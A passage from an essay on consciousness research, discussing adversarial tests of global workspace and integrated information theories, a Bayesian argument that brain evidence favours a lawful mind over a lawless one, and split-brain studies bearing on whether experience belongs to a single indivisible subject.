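To answer the first question, the researchers trained computer programs to recognise, from brain activity alone, which kind of picture a participant was seeing. Using electrodes at the back of the brain, the programs distinguished faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time. Using electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, they were right about 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This supports workspace theory. But participants also saw which way each face was turned, and the prefrontal electrodes gave the programs no information about that. If the workspace broadcasts everything a person is conscious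 of, the prefrontal activity should include the direction of the face too.

The worst result for global workspace theory came when the picture disappeared. A participant's experience changes when a face gives way to a blank screen, so the workspace should update. But none of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pair of bursts, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. The equipment was probably not at fault, because electrodes in visual areas detected the picture's disappearance and many prefrontal electrodes responded when it appeared.

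Integrated information theory passed the test of duration, because 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain registered activity for as long as the picture lasted. It failed the test of synchrony, because the synchrony that the researchers found was brief. Synchrony matters more to the theory because, according to the theory, the way parts of a network affect one another determines the experience. However, this failure is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

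Supporters of either theory can change their minds about which brain areas matter and keep the rest. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the mathematical or computational core of each theory is hard to test directly, so they tested its defenders' claims about the brain. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that such an experiment counts against a kind of prediction more than against a theory. On some theories, a state is conscious because the brain represents it, and the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what we see, so the missing information about faces is a problem for them too.

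Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige also checked how often experiments of this kind use pleasant or unpleasant experiences. By their usual standard, none in their sample did, and by their most generous standard 6 of 57 did. We can therefore learn little from this research so far about why a pinprick hurts, or even where in the brain the pain arises.

INTREPID, another collaboration between rivals, compares integrated information theory with two theories on which perception consists largely of prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, which uses an illusion in which a still dot seems to vanish when a pattern moves around it. Participants either look towards the place where the dot vanished or keep their eyes still while the display moves, so that the same image reaches the eye. One of the theories implies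 that the dot will reappear sooner when participants move their eyes. Data collection was under way when the design appeared in December 2025.

Another INTREPID experiment concerns the blind spot, the patch of each eye that has no light receptors. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, integrated information theory implies that differences in the brain's connections distort the space a person sees even where there is no neural activity. This prediction sets the theory apart, because on most theories silent neurons contribute nothing to experience. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the two Cogitate theories again in monkeys and mice, where researchers can interfere directly with the prefrontal cortex.

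### Why success would not show what the link is

Even if workspace theory had passed every test, the choice between identity and law would remain open, because both views would have predicted the same recordings. An identity theorist would conclude that experience is broadcasting, while Chalmers could accept the same results and conclude that a basic law gives an experience to any system that broadcasts.

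*Illuminating consciousness* (2026) points out that even integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with integrated information, is compatible with both physicalism and idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental. Negro reads the theory as also compatible with the view that the world is fundamentally neither physical nor mental. The blind-spot experiment could therefore support the theory without favouring any of these views.

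*From cacophony to hierarchy* relies on this neutrality. It assumes only that some rule connects brains with experiences and that researchers can discover it, which even people who believe that souls and bodies affect each other by law can accept. The paper sets aside "law-free dualism", on which no law connects mind and body, because nobody could then learn what a person felt by examining their brain. It also sets aside epiphenomenalism, because experiences without effects leave no evidence. That seems too hasty. Huxley believed that brain changes cause experiences as regularly as a clock's works strike its bell, so he would expect the same results as anyone else. His view can explain why people's reports follow a pattern, but it has difficulty explaining why we should trust them.

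The choice between identity and law therefore depends on arguments like Place's about which explains more. A discovery that particles move differently in conscious brains would also bear on the choice, but experiments like Cogitate's don't measure particles' paths.

### A lawful mind and a lawless one

Brain evidence counts against a lawless mind, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose researchers can recognise when Ann's brain returns to the same state, and they check whether she has the same experience. If the experience is a brain process, or a law links it to the brain state, she should report a match 99 times in 100, allowing for mistakes in measuring the brain or describing the experience. If her mind is lawless, suppose she would report a match 50 times in 100.

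| View | Chance of a match on one occasion | Chance of ten matches in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Experience is a brain process | 0.99 | about 0.904 |
| A law links brain states to experiences | 0.99 | about 0.904 |
| The brain affects a soul by law | 0.99 | about 0.904 |
| Experience follows no law | 0.50 | about 0.001 |

By Bayes's rule, each match multiplies the odds in favour of the law by 0.99/0.50, or 1.98, and ten matches multiply them by 1.98¹⁰, or about 926. Someone who began by thinking the lawless mind a hundred times more likely than the law would now think the law about nine times more likely. A mismatch has a chance of 0.01 if the law holds and 0.50 if the mind is lawless, so a single mismatch would divide the odds by 50. Ten matches and one mismatch would still multiply the odds in favour of the law by about 19.

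The view that we have lawful souls predicts every match as well as the process account does, so no number of matches changes the odds between the two. The evidence from anaesthesia doesn't refute souls in general, only souls that could feel without a brain or whose feelings follow no rule.

Real evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence in the example. Nobody's brain returns to exactly the same state, so researchers compare states that are alike in some respect, such as having a score above 0.31. Ten tests of one person on one morning also tell us less than ten tests of different people. If a mind follows no laws, not even statistical ones, then no law gives the odds of a match, and the figure of 0.50 is only a measure of how unsure an observer should be.

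These experiments also provide little evidence about choice. Hasker believes that the soul's feelings depend on the brain but that its free choices don't follow any law. The participants were looking at pictures or lying under an anaesthetic, and even ten thousand matches between brain states and sights would not show how Ann decides which finger to prick.

### Split brains and the single subject

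Split-brain surgery should help test the idea that experience belongs to a single soul with no parts. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives information from the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people the left one controls speech. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga flashed words and pictures in the left or right half of these patients' visual field. If the word "key" appeared on the left and "ring" on the right, a patient might say that he had seen "ring" while his left hand picked out a key by touch.

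Sperry concluded that there were two conscious minds in one head. This would be awkward for Swinburne, who holds that souls can't divide. He would have to say that a second soul arrived when the surgeon cut the fibres, or that there were two all along. Hasker avoids this difficulty because he allows that a soul can divide.

A defender of indivisible souls can answer that the hemisphere guiding the left hand feels nothing. *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* mentions split-brain patients, along with some people with damage to the visual cortex, among those who responded to things they did not consciously perceive. But a patient's inability to say he saw the word "key" is weak evidence that nobody saw it, because the hemisphere that received the word usually can't speak. That hemisphere can still understand simple words and choose the right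 object. Most people who think dogs have feelings rely on behaviour no more sophisticated than this.

More recent work has made it less clear that there are two minds. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose hemispheres had been surgically separated. Wherever something appeared in the visual field, the patients could report its presence and rough location equally well in words or with either hand. The older account predicts that they could speak only about what appeared on the right. But the patients couldn't tell whether a picture on the left was the same as one on the right. Pinto concluded that their perception was divided but their consciousness was not.

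Critics can explain the patients' success differently. Information may cross by smaller pathways lower in the brain, or one hemisphere may notice movements that the other has started, such as a turn of the eyes. Two conscious subjects in one patient, each with a little information about the other, might then answer like one. The experiment is suggestive, but it tested only two patients, which is too few to settle the question.

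In 2025, Tyler Santander, Michael Miller and colleagues used functional MRI to compare patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with a patient who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. After a complete cut, the activity of the two hemispheres was much less coordinated than normal. In the patient with the remaining fibres, coordination was close to normal. A small fraction of the connections seems to be enough for the hemispheres to work together.

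According to integrated information theory, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious, so the theory gives a definite answer in such cases. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that the two hemispheres together have a Φ of 10 and each has a Φ of 6. Then there is one subject. If cutting fibres lowers the whole brain's Φ to 5, there are suddenly two. Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so researchers can't check where this would happen. Some people will also see the sudden change in the number of subjects as a reason to doubt the law.

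Pinto's interpretation is in some ways worse for the argument from unity than Sperry's. Hasker reasoned that when you feel a prick and hear a bell together, a subject without parts must have both experiences. If Pinto is right, a single subject can see one picture on the left and another on the right without being able to bring them together. Being one subject would then not be enough to unify experience, which would also depend on the bundle of nerve fibres that was cut in these patients.
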